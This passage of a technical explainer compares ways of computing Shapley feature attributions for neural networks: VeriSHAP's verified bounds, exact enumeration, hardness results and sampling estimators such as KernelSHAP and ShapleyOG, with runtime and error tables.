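The activation function hardly affected the time to reach 10%, but it greatly affected the time to reach exact values. With tanh, going from 0.1% to exact took another 609 seconds. A ReLU neuron can output exactly zero throughout a branch, which helps VeriSHAP prune it, while tanh is never completely flat. This can't be the full explanation, because Swish is also smooth and took only 14 seconds for the same step. Few users of a tanh network would have reason to wait for the last 0.1%.

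The residual network took about four times as long as the plain ReLU network to reach 10%. It also has about eight times as many parameters, so the experiment does not show how much of the slowdown comes from the residual connections.

The same group isolated the effect of size by training Mushroom networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 32,768 neurons. The time needed to reach exact values grew linearly with the number of parameters. Among the small networks, it jumped only between one neuron and two, where the number of iterations also jumped.

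One would expect linear growth if every network required about the same number of splits, since the computation needed to bound a network with one hidden layer is proportional to its size. Boetius and colleagues suggest that the networks learned similar decision boundaries, as most reached 100% accuracy. They also point to similar observations in their earlier work on probabilities.

The result may not hold for harder tasks. On Mushroom, a larger network has nothing more to learn, whereas people usually choose a larger network because the task requires a more complicated function. The experiment also used only one test input and one baseline, the training mean, and varied only the network's width. Depth causes a different problem because each layer encloses its outputs in a box that includes combinations of values the layer cannot produce, and the next layer starts from that larger box. *Interval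 Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that earlier research attributes the looseness of IBP on trained networks to this wrapping effect.

Apart from these very wide Mushroom networks, all the tabular networks have fewer than 200 hidden neurons. The MNIST network has about 1,600 ReLU neurons, and the largest image network has about 16,600. Verification can handle larger networks for other kinds of explanation. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) computed robust explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of non-linear activations. Robust explanations identify features that guarantee a prediction and do not require an average over all coalitions.

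### Harder images

The exact result for the handwritten digit with an all-zeros baseline is the most favourable of the image results. Boetius and colleagues also tried three other image datasets, explaining one image from each:

- FashionMNIST: the score for "ankle boot" on a greyscale picture of a boot, with both an all-zeros and a mean baseline
- CIFAR10: the score for "cat" on a small colour photograph of a cat
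- GTSRB: the score for "pass on the right" on a photograph of a German traffic sign

For FashionMNIST, they used a regular grid of pixel blocks and a 900-second limit, as for the digits. For the two colour datasets, they divided each picture into regions with image segmentation algorithms and used the mean training image as the baseline. They also reduced the batch size from 4,096 to 1,024 branches and raised the time limit to two hours because these networks are larger.

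The paper shows the results as coloured maps of the attributions without tabulating runtimes, so they are hard to compare with the tabular results. The longer limit alone shows that these problems are much harder than the digit that took 34 seconds. One likely reason is that a colour photograph rarely matches the mean image anywhere, so few regions drop out of the calculation. A boot also covers more of its picture than a pen stroke does, so fewer blocks are blank even with an all-zeros baseline.

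### Making a problem easier

If the bounds stay loose under the best settings, a user can accept a wider interval, change the question or change the network.

**A looser target** is the simplest option where it saves time, as it did on Auto but not on Default. However, it may leave the signs and order of small attributions unknown.

**Grouping features**, as with the blocks of pixels in the digit experiment, reduces the number of coalitions. The code published by sen-uni-kn lets users choose the number of image patches. However, each group gets only one attribution, which may differ from the sum of its members' separate attributions. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) with an input of ones and a baseline of zeros outputs 1 only when all three features are present, so each has an attribution of 1/3. If features 2 and 3 form a group, the group gets 1/2 instead of 2/3, and feature 1 also gets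 1/2. Grouping preserves the sums when features interact only in pairs, as in the running example.

Using a single baseline instead of 100 background rows cuts the number of boxes per branch by a factor of 100, which is why Boetius and colleagues used one in the network-size experiment. But it also changes the attributions. Using ten background rows is a compromise that changes them less.

**Training the network to be easy to bound** can reduce the looseness. IBP's operations allow gradient-based training, so developers can add the width of the bounds to the training loss. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) does this with IBP bounds over a given input box. For Shapley attributions, a natural choice would be the box between a training input and its baseline.

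Most experience with such training comes from certified robustness, which aims to prove that small input changes cannot alter a prediction. IBP is the usual choice for that training, despite its looseness, because it is easier to optimise. Tighter methods are more common in verification after training, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* explains. IBP proved far more than CROWN did for the digit classifiers described earlier, which shows how strongly training can affect the bounds.

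There are two obstacles to using these networks for Shapley bounds. Robustness training usually involves small boxes, but a coalition can replace a feature entirely. The training also targets a different quantity. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), IBP provides lower bounds on the differences between the correct class's score and the other scores, whereas Shapley bounds need both a lower and an upper bound on the output being explained. The method's time and memory requirements also make it infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness.

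Removing weights from a trained network is another way to tighten its bounds. When IBP passes through a linear layer, the width of a neuron's interval is

Σ |wⱼ| · (width of input j)

Setting a weight to zero can therefore only reduce this width, and ReLU never increases it. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports substantially narrower bounds after removing weights, even when further training followed. Further training can enlarge the remaining weights, so narrower bounds are not guaranteed.

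These works studied robustness and optimisation, and it is an open question how much the same techniques would speed up VeriSHAP. The techniques also require retraining, which produces a different network, so they cannot be used to explain a decision that an existing network has already made.

**Choosing a simpler kind of model** can remove the need for bounds. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* gives exact algorithms for tensor networks, a class of models that can also compress neural networks. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study networks that are sums of smaller networks, each of which takes only a few features as input. When each smaller network takes a single feature, that feature's marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so its attribution requires only two evaluations of the smaller network per background row. But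 such a model cannot represent interactions between features, which can make it less accurate.

Allowing each part to see two features restores some of that accuracy and keeps Shapley attributions easy to compute. Because they are linear in the value function, one can compute them for each part separately and add them up. The running example has this form:

| Part | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
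|---|---|---|---|
| 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₃) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Each part takes two features, so it has only four coalitions. With 60 features and one part for every pair, a single baseline would require 1,770 · 4 = 7,080 evaluations of small networks, compared with more than 10^18 evaluations of a general network. Refaeli and colleagues studied a different problem, finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction, and proved that it remains hard in the worst case even if each part takes only a fixed number of features.

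## Runtime compared with exact enumeration

Anyone who needs exact attributions for an existing network has a standard alternative to VeriSHAP: exact enumeration.

### The cost of each method

Enumeration needs the value function for all 2^n coalitions, and each value takes one run of the network per background row. With 20 features and 100 rows, that is about 105 million runs. One pass over the coalitions is enough for all the features, because the Shapley formula can be rearranged so that each value appears only once per feature:

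φᵢ = Σ λ(|S| − 1) · v(S) over all S with i, minus Σ λ(|S|) · v(S) over all S without i

The program computes v(S), multiplies it by the right weight, and adds it to or subtracts it from the running total for each feature.

The runtime of bounding is the number of branches multiplied by the time one propagation takes. The number of branches can also grow exponentially with the number of features, so neither method is fast in the worst case.

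A search that ends with B branches bounds 2B − 1 boxes. If bounding a box takes as long as c evaluations of a coalition, the search takes as long as about 2B·c evaluations, whereas enumeration requires 2^n. Bounding is therefore faster only if the final branches contain more than roughly 2c coalitions on average.

For IBP, c is about 2, so the average branch must contain more than four coalitions for bounding to be faster than enumeration. In the running example, the shared version ended with five branches for eight coalitions, or 1.6 per branch. It bounded nine boxes, which took as much computation as about 18 evaluations, while enumeration needs eight.

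### What the hardness results prove

The number of branches can't stay small for every network unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. Several groups have proved such results, but for different networks and value functions.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that for independent features, where the conditional and background value functions agree, computing Shapley attributions is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. One direction of the proof follows from efficiency, since subtracting the sum of the attributions from the output for x gives the average. The average is #P-hard to compute even for a single sigmoid neuron whose inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is at least as hard for sigmoid networks, which include this case.

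*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* extends the result to binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. One hidden layer is enough to encode a logical formula made of clauses that must all hold. Each hidden neuron checks one clause, and the output neuron switches on only if every clause is true. The average output then gives the number of inputs that satisfy the formula, which is #P-hard to compute.

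The same paper shows that width matters more than depth for binarized networks. If the number of neurons per layer is fixed, computing the attributions takes polynomial time, however many layers there are. But the running time contains a factor of R^W, where W is the width and R is the largest number of active inputs that any neuron needs to switch on. With R = 10 and W = 32, that factor is 10^32. The result also depends on the restricted weights, since computing the attributions is hard even for a single ordinary sigmoid neuron.

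These proofs average over all possible inputs, but people don't usually compute attributions that way. With 100 background rows, the average output takes only 100 runs of the network, so the argument from efficiency no longer shows that exact Shapley values are hard to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) study the simplest case, a single baseline, in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm computes exact Shapley values for sigmoid networks unless P = co-NP, which few computer scientists believe.

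The proof uses a weighted vote, in which each voter has a certain number of votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. A sigmoid network can imitate this by outputting a value close to 1 for winning coalitions and close to 0 for losing ones. Adding a voter never turns a win into a loss, so no marginal contribution is negative. A voter's Shapley value is therefore zero only if that voter never affects the result. Deciding whether a voter never affects the result is co-NP-complete, and an algorithm that computes the attributions would decide it.

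For ReLU, the theorem covers recurrent networks, which process their input as a sequence. The argument also works for ordinary ReLU networks. Let t be the coalition's votes minus the quota, both whole numbers. Then

ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t)

is 1 if t ≥ 0 and 0 if t ≤ −1, so two hidden neurons reproduce the vote exactly. This means that even finding out whether an attribution is positive can be hard, for a network with one hidden layer and one baseline.

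Approximating attributions can also be hard. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, studied logical formulas that are true if at least one of several conditions holds. Under standard assumptions, no efficient randomised algorithm can approximate the attributions for all such formulas to within a small relative error, or reliably tell which of two features has the larger attribution. Small neural networks can represent these formulas, so the same limits apply to networks in general. A small relative error is a strict requirement, though, because some attributions are tiny. An error measured against the network's output, as in VeriSHAP's targets, is easier to achieve.

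The theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network as the number of features grows, but they don't determine how long a particular network will take. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles and elections, and a network trained on loan data may be nothing like them. Exact Shapley values are easy to compute even for the voting network when all the votes are small whole numbers, because one can count how many coalitions of each size reach each total. Exact enumeration is also feasible for small problems. With 20 features, a computer can go through all of the roughly one million coalitions.

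### Models with fast exact algorithms

Exact attributions take polynomial time for some models. The simplest are linear regression and additive models, which are sums of single-feature functions. They are simple because a feature's marginal contribution does not depend on which other features are present.

Decision trees are more interesting because features can interact in them, and the reason they are easy connects them to VeriSHAP. Take a single baseline z and one leaf of the tree. To reach that leaf, an input has to pass every test on the path from the root. For each feature on the path, there are four possibilities:

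- Both x and z have values that pass, so the feature is free.
- Only the value from x passes, so the coalition must include the feature.
- Only the value from z passes, so the coalition must exclude it.
- Neither passes, so no coalition reaches the leaf.

The coalitions that reach a leaf therefore form a branch on which the value function is constant. VeriSHAP has to search for such branches, whereas a tree's leaves already define them.

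Suppose a leaf has the value c, and its branch includes a features and excludes b. By the formula for branch weights, each included feature gains c/(a · C(a + b, a)) and each excluded feature loses c/(b · C(a + b, a)). Adding this up over all leaves gives the exact attributions. The five branches of the running example can serve as the leaves of a tree. The four that include feature 1 have these values:

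| Features included | Features excluded | Leaf value c | Added to φ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The fifth leaf, for coalitions without feature 1, has the value 0, so the total is 1.5, as before. The work grows with the number of leaves rather than coalitions, and a background dataset only requires repeating the calculation for each row.

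Many popular models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Because Shapley values are linear, these models' attributions are just as easy to compute as a single tree's. But Marzouk and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard, even with one baseline, if the model outputs the trees' majority vote instead. The difficulty also depends on the value function. Van den Broeck and colleagues found that the problem is #P-hard with the conditional value function and a dataset as the distribution, even for models that just output one of their features.

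Arenas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for a class of logical circuits that includes yes-or-no decision trees. Leopoldo Bertossi, one of the colleagues, and a co-author applied it to binary neural networks by first compiling the networks into such circuits.

Tensor networks, which represent a large table of numbers as a set of smaller linked tables, are only partly tractable. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* gives an exact algorithm for all of them but proves that the general problem is #P-hard. The fast results apply to tensor trains, in which the small tables form a chain. A tensor train computes its output by multiplying matrices, one for each feature:

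f(x) = A₁(x₁) · A₂(x₂) · … · Aₙ(xₙ)

The first and last matrices are a single row and a single column, so the product is a number. This form allows averaging over coalitions one feature at a time. In Owen's version of the Shapley formula, each feature joins the coalition independently with probability t. The expected output is the product of the matrices t·Aⱼ(xⱼ) + (1 − t)·Aⱼ(zⱼ), which takes n matrix multiplications instead of 2^n evaluations. To get the attribution of feature i, one replaces its matrix in this product with Aᵢ(xᵢ) − Aᵢ(zᵢ) and averages the result over t. The paper uses a different construction, with a second tensor train for the Shapley weights. With enough processors, the running time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

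None of these algorithms applies directly to an ordinary trained network. One could train a tree to imitate the network and compute the tree's Shapley values exactly, but those values would come with no guarantee for the network.

### Measured runtimes

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, the enumeration algorithm in the SHAP library. They explained the first ten test inputs of each tabular dataset, using 100 background rows, one GPU with 48 GB of memory and a time limit of 600 seconds. The table shows median runtimes in seconds. A dash means that ExactSHAP ran out of GPU memory or that VeriSHAP did not reach the target.

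| Dataset (features) | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, 10% | VeriSHAP, 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity (16) | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German (20) | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom (22) | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default (23) | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto (25) | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel (27) | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| BreastCancer (30) | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing (38) | – | 269 | – | – |
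| Sonar (60) | – | 13 | – | – |

Enumeration was faster on the two smallest datasets and failed on all the others. VeriSHAP found exact values for datasets with up to 25 features, and reached 1% for up to 30 features and 10% for 60. Three more datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, are missing from the table because VeriSHAP could not bound their Shapley values tightly.

The gap on the small datasets is weak evidence of how the algorithms compare. VeriSHAP took 18 seconds on Obesity, which has only 65,536 coalitions, but 13 seconds to reach 10% on Sonar, so most of the time on Obesity was probably start-up work that doesn't depend on the number of coalitions.

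Runtimes on the larger datasets varied more between inputs. The middle half of the BreastCancer runs took between 271 and 564 seconds to reach 1%, and the middle half of the Annealing runs took between 124 and 315 seconds to reach 10%. On Sonar, the middle half all took about 13 seconds.

### Enumerating in batches

Exact enumeration can avoid running out of memory. With the rearranged formula above, a program needs to keep only one running total per feature, so it can evaluate the coalitions in batches, updating the totals and discarding each batch before starting the next.

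ExactSHAP failed where it would be expected to if it built all the network inputs at once. With 32-bit numbers, the inputs for German take up 2^20 · 100 · 20 · 4 bytes, or 8.4 GB. The inputs for Mushroom take up 37 GB, and the outputs of the network's eight hidden neurons add 13 GB, bringing the total above the GPU's 48 GB.

The paper does not include timings for enumeration in batches, but the two ExactSHAP runtimes allow a rough estimate. Going from 65,536 coalitions to 1,048,576 added five seconds, or about 5 microseconds per coalition, on top of a fixed cost of about 4 seconds. If that rate held for larger problems, enumeration would take:

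| Dataset (features) | Coalitions | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (22) | 4.2 million | 25 seconds |
| Default (23) | 8.4 million | 46 seconds |
| Auto (25) | 34 million | 175 seconds |
| Steel (27) | 134 million | 11 minutes |
| BreastCancer (30) | 1.1 billion | 1.5 hours |
| Annealing (38) | 275 billion | 16 days |
| Sonar (60) | 1.2 × 10^18 | 186,000 years |

On these figures, VeriSHAP has no advantage for exact values on the tabular datasets. It would take as long as enumeration on Mushroom, almost three times as long on Default and nearly twice as long on Auto. Its exact runs averaged 6, 16 and 9 microseconds per coalition, respectively, so the extra time spent on each box cancelled out any time it saved by pruning.

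VeriSHAP's advantage over exact enumeration is in computing partial bounds on larger problems. It reached a half-range of 1% in about half the estimated enumeration time on Steel and 1/17 of it on BreastCancer. On Annealing, it reached 10% in under five minutes, compared with 16 days for exact values. However, a half-range of 10% is less informative than exact values and may leave the signs of most attributions undetermined.

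### How far to trust the estimate

This extrapolation is uncertain because it rests on only two points. The published times are rounded to whole seconds, so the true rate could be about 4 to 6 microseconds per coalition. The points also come from different networks. The Obesity network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, while the German network has one hidden layer of eight and needs about a tenth as many multiplications. Enumeration could therefore be slower than estimated on Default and Auto, whose networks are much larger than German's.

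But the size of the network may hardly matter at this speed. One run of the German network takes 168 multiplications, so a coalition with 100 background rows takes 16,800. A modern data-centre GPU can do more than ten trillion multiplications per second, so it would need about 2 nanoseconds for them. Almost all of the measured 5 microseconds must have gone into something else, such as building the inputs and moving them in memory. A more efficient program could probably enumerate much faster. VeriSHAP's code may have room for improvement too, so the comparison depends on the implementations as much as on the algorithms.

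A faster program would raise the limit of enumeration only slightly, because each extra feature doubles the work. If the program were a thousand times faster, at 5 nanoseconds per coalition, BreastCancer would take about ten seconds including the fixed cost, and Annealing about 23 minutes. VeriSHAP would lose its lead on BreastCancer and be only five times faster on Annealing. Sonar would still take 186 years to enumerate. The results for 27 and 30 features therefore depend on how efficiently the enumeration is written, but the result for 60 features does not.

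Enumeration can also skip coalitions that make no difference. The attribution for a background dataset is the average of the attributions for its rows, so a program can handle one row at a time. Any feature with the same value in that row as in the explained input has zero attribution and can be left out. Mushroom's features are all categories, such as cap colour and odour, so a background mushroom will often match the explained one on several of them. If it matches on eight of the 22, only 2^14 coalitions remain for that row, 256 times fewer. VeriSHAP could also process the rows separately, but neither method would gain much on datasets of continuous measurements like Sonar, where matches are rare.

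The same shortcut may make enumeration feasible even for the handwritten digit with 64 blocks, because a program could first drop the blocks without ink. A fair test would use an image and a baseline that differ in every block.

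## Runtime compared with statistical estimation

Estimators work for any number of features, and users control the runtime by choosing how many coalitions to sample. Their accuracy depends on that number and on the estimation method.

### Sampling orderings

φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature i switches, taken over all n! orderings of the features. Permutation sampling, the simplest estimator, averages over M random orderings instead.

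One ordering takes n + 1 coalition values. The method is unbiased, so its estimates average out to the exact attributions over many runs, but it uses each value for at most two features, the one that has just joined the coalition and the one that joins next. Most newer estimators use each value for all the features.

### Fitting a model to the coalition values

KernelSHAP approximates the value function by an additive model:

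g(S) = v(no features) + Σ βᵢ, summed over every i in S

The coefficients βᵢ have to add up to v(all features) − v(no features). Among the coefficients that do, KernelSHAP picks those that minimise

Σ w(|S|) · [v(S) − g(S)]², with w(k) = (n − 1)/(C(n, k) · k · (n − k))

where the sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. Lundberg and Lee showed that the best coefficients are exactly the Shapley attributions.

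In the three-feature network, all six remaining coalitions have weight 1/3. The coefficients add up to 2, so g({2, 3}) = 2 − β₁. Setting β₁ = 2 fits v({2, 3}) = 0 exactly, and setting β₁ = 1 fits v({1}) = 1 exactly. Because the two coalitions have equal weight, the best overall fit is the average, β₁ = 1.5. The same calculation gives 1 and −0.5 for the other two features.

An estimator uses only the coalitions it has sampled. The regression gives attributions of 1.6, 0.6 and −0.2 when the sample is {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2}, whereas it gives the exact attributions from the same number of evaluations when the sample is {1}, {2, 3}, {3} and {1, 2}.

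The better sample consists of two complementary pairs: {1} with {2, 3}, and {3} with {1, 2}. Sampling every coalition together with its complement is called paired sampling. To see why it helps, split the value function into two parts, where S′ is the complement of S:

- odd part: ½ · [v(S) − v(S′)]
- even part: ½ · [v(S) + v(S′)]

The even part has no effect on the attributions because it has the same value for a coalition S and its complement S′. Feature i's marginal contribution to the even part when it joins a coalition of size k therefore cancels its contribution when it joins the coalition of the n − 1 − k remaining features, which has the same Shapley weight. Evaluating both S and S′ gives the odd part for that pair exactly and removes the even part, which would only add noise.

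For the coalitions {1}, {2} and {3} of the example, the odd part is 0.5, 0 and −1.5. Each number is the feature's attribution minus 1, which is half the total of 2. Whenever features interact only in pairs, the odd part has this form and an additive model fits it perfectly. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) credits Mayer and Wüthrich with the proof that KernelSHAP with paired sampling is exact in such cases. It adds the general explanation that pairing makes the regression fit the odd and even parts separately.

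Pairing doesn't help every estimator. For estimators that take a weighted average of the coalition values, it lowers the mean squared error if the product v(S) · v(S′) is positive on average (Li, Yu and Low, 2026, *Adalina*).

Leverage SHAP keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples coalitions according to their leverage, a standard measure of how much one data point can influence a regression. With 60 features, if coalitions were sampled in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights, about 11% of them would have a single feature and 0.7% would have 30. Leverage SHAP samples every size equally often, at 1.7% each.

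Regression MSR replaces the additive model with a more flexible one, such as an ensemble of decision trees. The trees' exact attributions are fast to compute, so by linearity the method only has to estimate the attribution of the difference between v and the trees. It does this with a sampling method called maximum sample reuse (MSR). The version with trees is called TreeMSR, and the version with a linear model is called LinearMSR.

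Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, found that these methods have more in common than their constructions suggest. Up to a small remainder, each estimate has the form

φᵢ(h) + average of rᵢ(S) · [v(S) − h(S)] over the sampled coalitions

Here h is a model of the value function and rᵢ(S) is a weight that depends on how the estimator samples. Regression MSR fits h explicitly, while KernelSHAP defines it implicitly through its regression. The error therefore depends on how well h fits and on which coalitions the estimator draws. For a fixed h, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many evaluations.

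### Estimators from 2026

OddSHAP, the method from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, fits a richer model than KernelSHAP does, but only to the odd part of the value function. It writes the value function as a sum of terms, each a product of +1s and −1s that record whether certain features are present. Terms with an even number of features belong to the even part, so OddSHAP leaves them out. This halves the number of candidate terms and lets OddSHAP fit interactions among three or more features from the same sample.

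All the methods described so far decide how to sample before evaluating any coalitions. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each coalition based on the values of the earlier ones. It models the value function with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every coalition, including those not yet evaluated. At each step, it picks the coalition whose evaluation is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the attributions the most.

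Choosing the coalitions takes a lot of computation, so the method suits value functions that are slow to evaluate, such as those that require retraining a model for every coalition. In a test with 111 features, choosing 2,048 coalitions took 23 hours, not counting the evaluations.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cut this to 51 seconds. It models only the odd part, selects coalitions in complementary pairs and refits the Gaussian process only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. Across 15 test problems, it was 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, with about the same accuracy on average.

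### Accuracy and cost in a November 2026 benchmark

The same paper compares ShapleyOG with six estimators that do not adapt their sampling. The comparison covers 15 problems with 13 to 111 features, and each estimator was run on 30 inputs per problem. The table gives the typical error after 2,048 evaluations for four of the problems. The error is the length of the error vector as a percentage of the length of the exact attribution vector.

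| Estimator | DINOv2 (16) | Churn (19) | Bankruptcy (64) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 13% | 9.2% | 11% | 9.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 12% | 7.3% | 21% | 13% |
| Leverage SHAP | 6.5% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Regression MSR | 2.8% | 2.0% | 13% | 15% |
| OddSHAP | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| ShapleyOG | 2.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

DINOv2 is an image classifier that uses 16 image patches as features. The Churn model is a neural network for tabular data, and the Bankruptcy and Crime models are tree ensembles.

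The estimators also improve at different rates. On Crime, increasing the evaluations from 2,048 to 8,192 halved the error of permutation sampling to 4.6%, as the square-root rule predicts. ShapleyOG's error fell by more than half, from 1.7% to 0.7%, probably because its model of the value function improves as the sample grows.

ShapleyOG had the lowest error on most problems. With 8,192 evaluations, however, OddSHAP was more accurate on four of the smaller tabular problems, and Regression MSR was more accurate on DINOv2.

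When one evaluation took 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every competitor given the same total time, but at 0.01 seconds OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. For 2,048 evaluations, ShapleyOG's own computations took 41 seconds with 16 features and 84 seconds with 111.

That rules it out for small tabular networks like those in the VeriSHAP experiments. At the earlier estimate of 5 microseconds per coalition, a program could evaluate eight million coalitions in 41 seconds, nearly twice as many as Mushroom has. Enumeration or a simple estimator with a huge sample makes more sense for these networks.

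### Confidence intervals, posteriors and certified bounds

The benchmark measures errors by comparing estimates with exact attributions. Users don't have exact attributions, so they need another way to judge an estimate. Suppose three methods each report the interval [1.2, 1.7] for feature 1 of the running example, whose exact attribution is 1.5. The interval's meaning depends on the method that produced it.

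A procedure that produces 95% confidence intervals misses the exact attribution in about one run in twenty, and the user can't tell whether a given run is one of them.

A 95% range from a Bayesian posterior, like those from ShaplEIG and ShapleyOG, shows how plausible different attributions are, given the evaluated coalitions and a prior assumption about the value function. Both methods assume that coalitions with similar members tend to have similar values. The range can be too narrow for a network that breaks this assumption, such as one whose output jumps when one particular combination of features is present.

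A surprising coalition value doesn't automatically widen the range, because the posterior covariance depends on which coalitions the method has evaluated and on the fitted parameters of the Gaussian process. The values affect the width only through those parameters. Rundel and colleagues measured the error of the posterior means, which does not measure how often the ranges contain the exact attributions.

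If the interval is a **certified bound**, it contains the exact attribution whatever the network looks like.

These differences matter only while some coalitions remain unevaluated. ShaplEIG's estimates become exact once it has evaluated every coalition, as KernelSHAP's do.

### How many samples a guarantee requires

Some sampling guarantees hold for any sample size, without a normal approximation. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. Take M independent draws that all lie in a range of width R. The probability that their average differs from the true mean by ε or more is at most

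2 · exp(−2Mε²/R²)

In permutation sampling, each ordering gives one independent draw for feature i, with mean φᵢ. Suppose there are 60 features and every marginal contribution lies in [−1, 1], so R = 2. The user wants all 60 estimates to be within 0.1 of the exact attributions, with a total failure probability of 5%.

1. For one feature, the failure probability is at most 2 · exp(−M · 0.1²/2).
2. The probability that at least one of the 60 estimates fails is at most 60 times as large, or 120 · exp(−0.005 · M).
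3. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives M = ln(2,400)/0.005, which is about 1,557 orderings.
4. Each ordering takes 61 coalition values, so the total is about 95,000.

Step 2 doesn't require the features to be independent, so they can all share the same orderings. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Shapley Context Pruning*, for a method that selects useful sentences for a language model. In the notation used here, if the value function lies between 0 and B, all n errors are at most B · √(2 · ln(2n/δ)/M) with probability at least 1 − δ.

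The formula shows which demands are costly:

| Change to the example | Orderings |
|---|---|
| None | 1,557 |
| 120 features instead of 60 | 1,696 |
| Failure probability of one in a million | 3,721 |
| Error of 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 155,665 |

Adding features or lowering the failure probability slightly increases the number of orderings needed, because both appear only inside a logarithm. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many orderings, or about 9.5 million coalition values.

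Sampling needs little extra computation to make its failure probability tiny, which weakens the case for certified bounds. Few users would care about the difference between certainty and a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. However, the sampling guarantee holds only if the user knows the range of the marginal contributions in advance. The largest marginal contribution in a sample cannot be used to set this range, because an unsampled coalition may have a larger one.

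Bound propagation can supply the range of marginal contributions that Hoeffding's inequality requires. One pass over the box containing all coalitions gives a proven interval for the value function. If the interval has width W, every marginal contribution lies in [−W, W], and the inequality applies without further assumptions about the network.

Tighter bounds on a feature's marginal contribution reduce the number of orderings that must be sampled, because that number grows with the square of the range. For feature 3 of the running example, IBP bounds the marginal contribution within [−3, 2], while the true range is [−1, 0]. The IBP range is five times as wide, so it requires 25 times as many orderings.

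Splitting could further reduce the number of draws needed. After a split on feature 2, IBP bounds feature 1's contribution to [2, 3] on one branch and [0, 1] on the other. If half the draws come from each branch, the relevant range is 1 wide instead of 3, so a ninth as many draws are enough. VeriSHAP does not combine bounding and sampling in this way.

A rough comparison for Sonar, the dataset with 60 features, suggests that sampling can be faster than VeriSHAP. If the first bounds on the value function are as wide as the output itself, sampling needs 95,000 coalition values to reach an error of 10% of the output, which takes about half a second at 5 microseconds per value. VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to reach a half-range of 10%. Sampling would reach an error of 1% in about 47 seconds, whereas VeriSHAP did not reach that target in ten minutes.

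If the first bounds are ten times wider, sampling needs 100 times as many values and would take 47 seconds to get within 10% and 80 minutes to get within 1%. The comparison therefore depends on the width of the first bounds, which Boetius and colleagues do not list for Sonar. The 5-microsecond figure also comes from smaller problems.

Hoeffding's inequality is also pessimistic, because it allows for contributions that take only the two extreme values of their range. Related inequalities that use the measured variance often need fewer samples, but they still require a known range.

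Some users care more about the combined error of all the attributions than about the largest one. For the square root of the sum of squared errors, Li, Yu and Low prove that the following number of coalition values is enough:

(4 · n · D · C²/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

C bounds the absolute value of v, and D depends on n. The formula for D gives about 7.6 for 60 features. Adding a constant to v doesn't change any attribution, so values between 0 and 1 can be shifted to between −½ and ½, which makes C = ½. A combined error of 0.1 with a 5% failure probability then requires about 170,000 values of v.

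With permutation sampling and a separate bound for each feature, each of the 60 errors would have to be below 0.1/√60, or about 0.013, which takes about 5.7 million values. Bounding all the errors together reduces the number of values needed by a factor of more than 30.

### VeriSHAP's comparison with estimators

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with four estimators on Mushroom, Default and Auto, the three largest datasets for which they had exact values. They increased each estimator's sample size until it ran out of GPU memory and repeated every run 100 times. For each run, they recorded the largest error in any feature's attribution.

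No estimator matched the accuracy of VeriSHAP's final values, which are exact. An estimator generally has some error until it has covered all the coalitions.

The table gives the time in seconds for 100 repetitions at the largest sample size that fitted in memory.

| Estimator | Mushroom (22) | Default (23) | Auto (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 346 | 123 | 351 |
| Leverage SHAP | 291 | 324 | 314 |
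| LinearMSR | 267 | 270 | 274 |
| TreeMSR | 895 | 132 | 341 |

VeriSHAP's median times to compute exact values were 25, 133 and 316 seconds, which made it faster than 100 runs of KernelSHAP on Mushroom and Auto. Boetius and colleagues conclude that VeriSHAP complements estimators when users need high accuracy and precision.

A single run takes about a hundredth of the time in the table, or between one and nine seconds. The comparison counts 100 runs to measure the variance, but other ways of estimating the error take less computation. Covert and Lee's method and *shapr* need only one run, as does Hoeffding's inequality if the range is known. A user could also divide one large sample into ten parts and compare their estimates.

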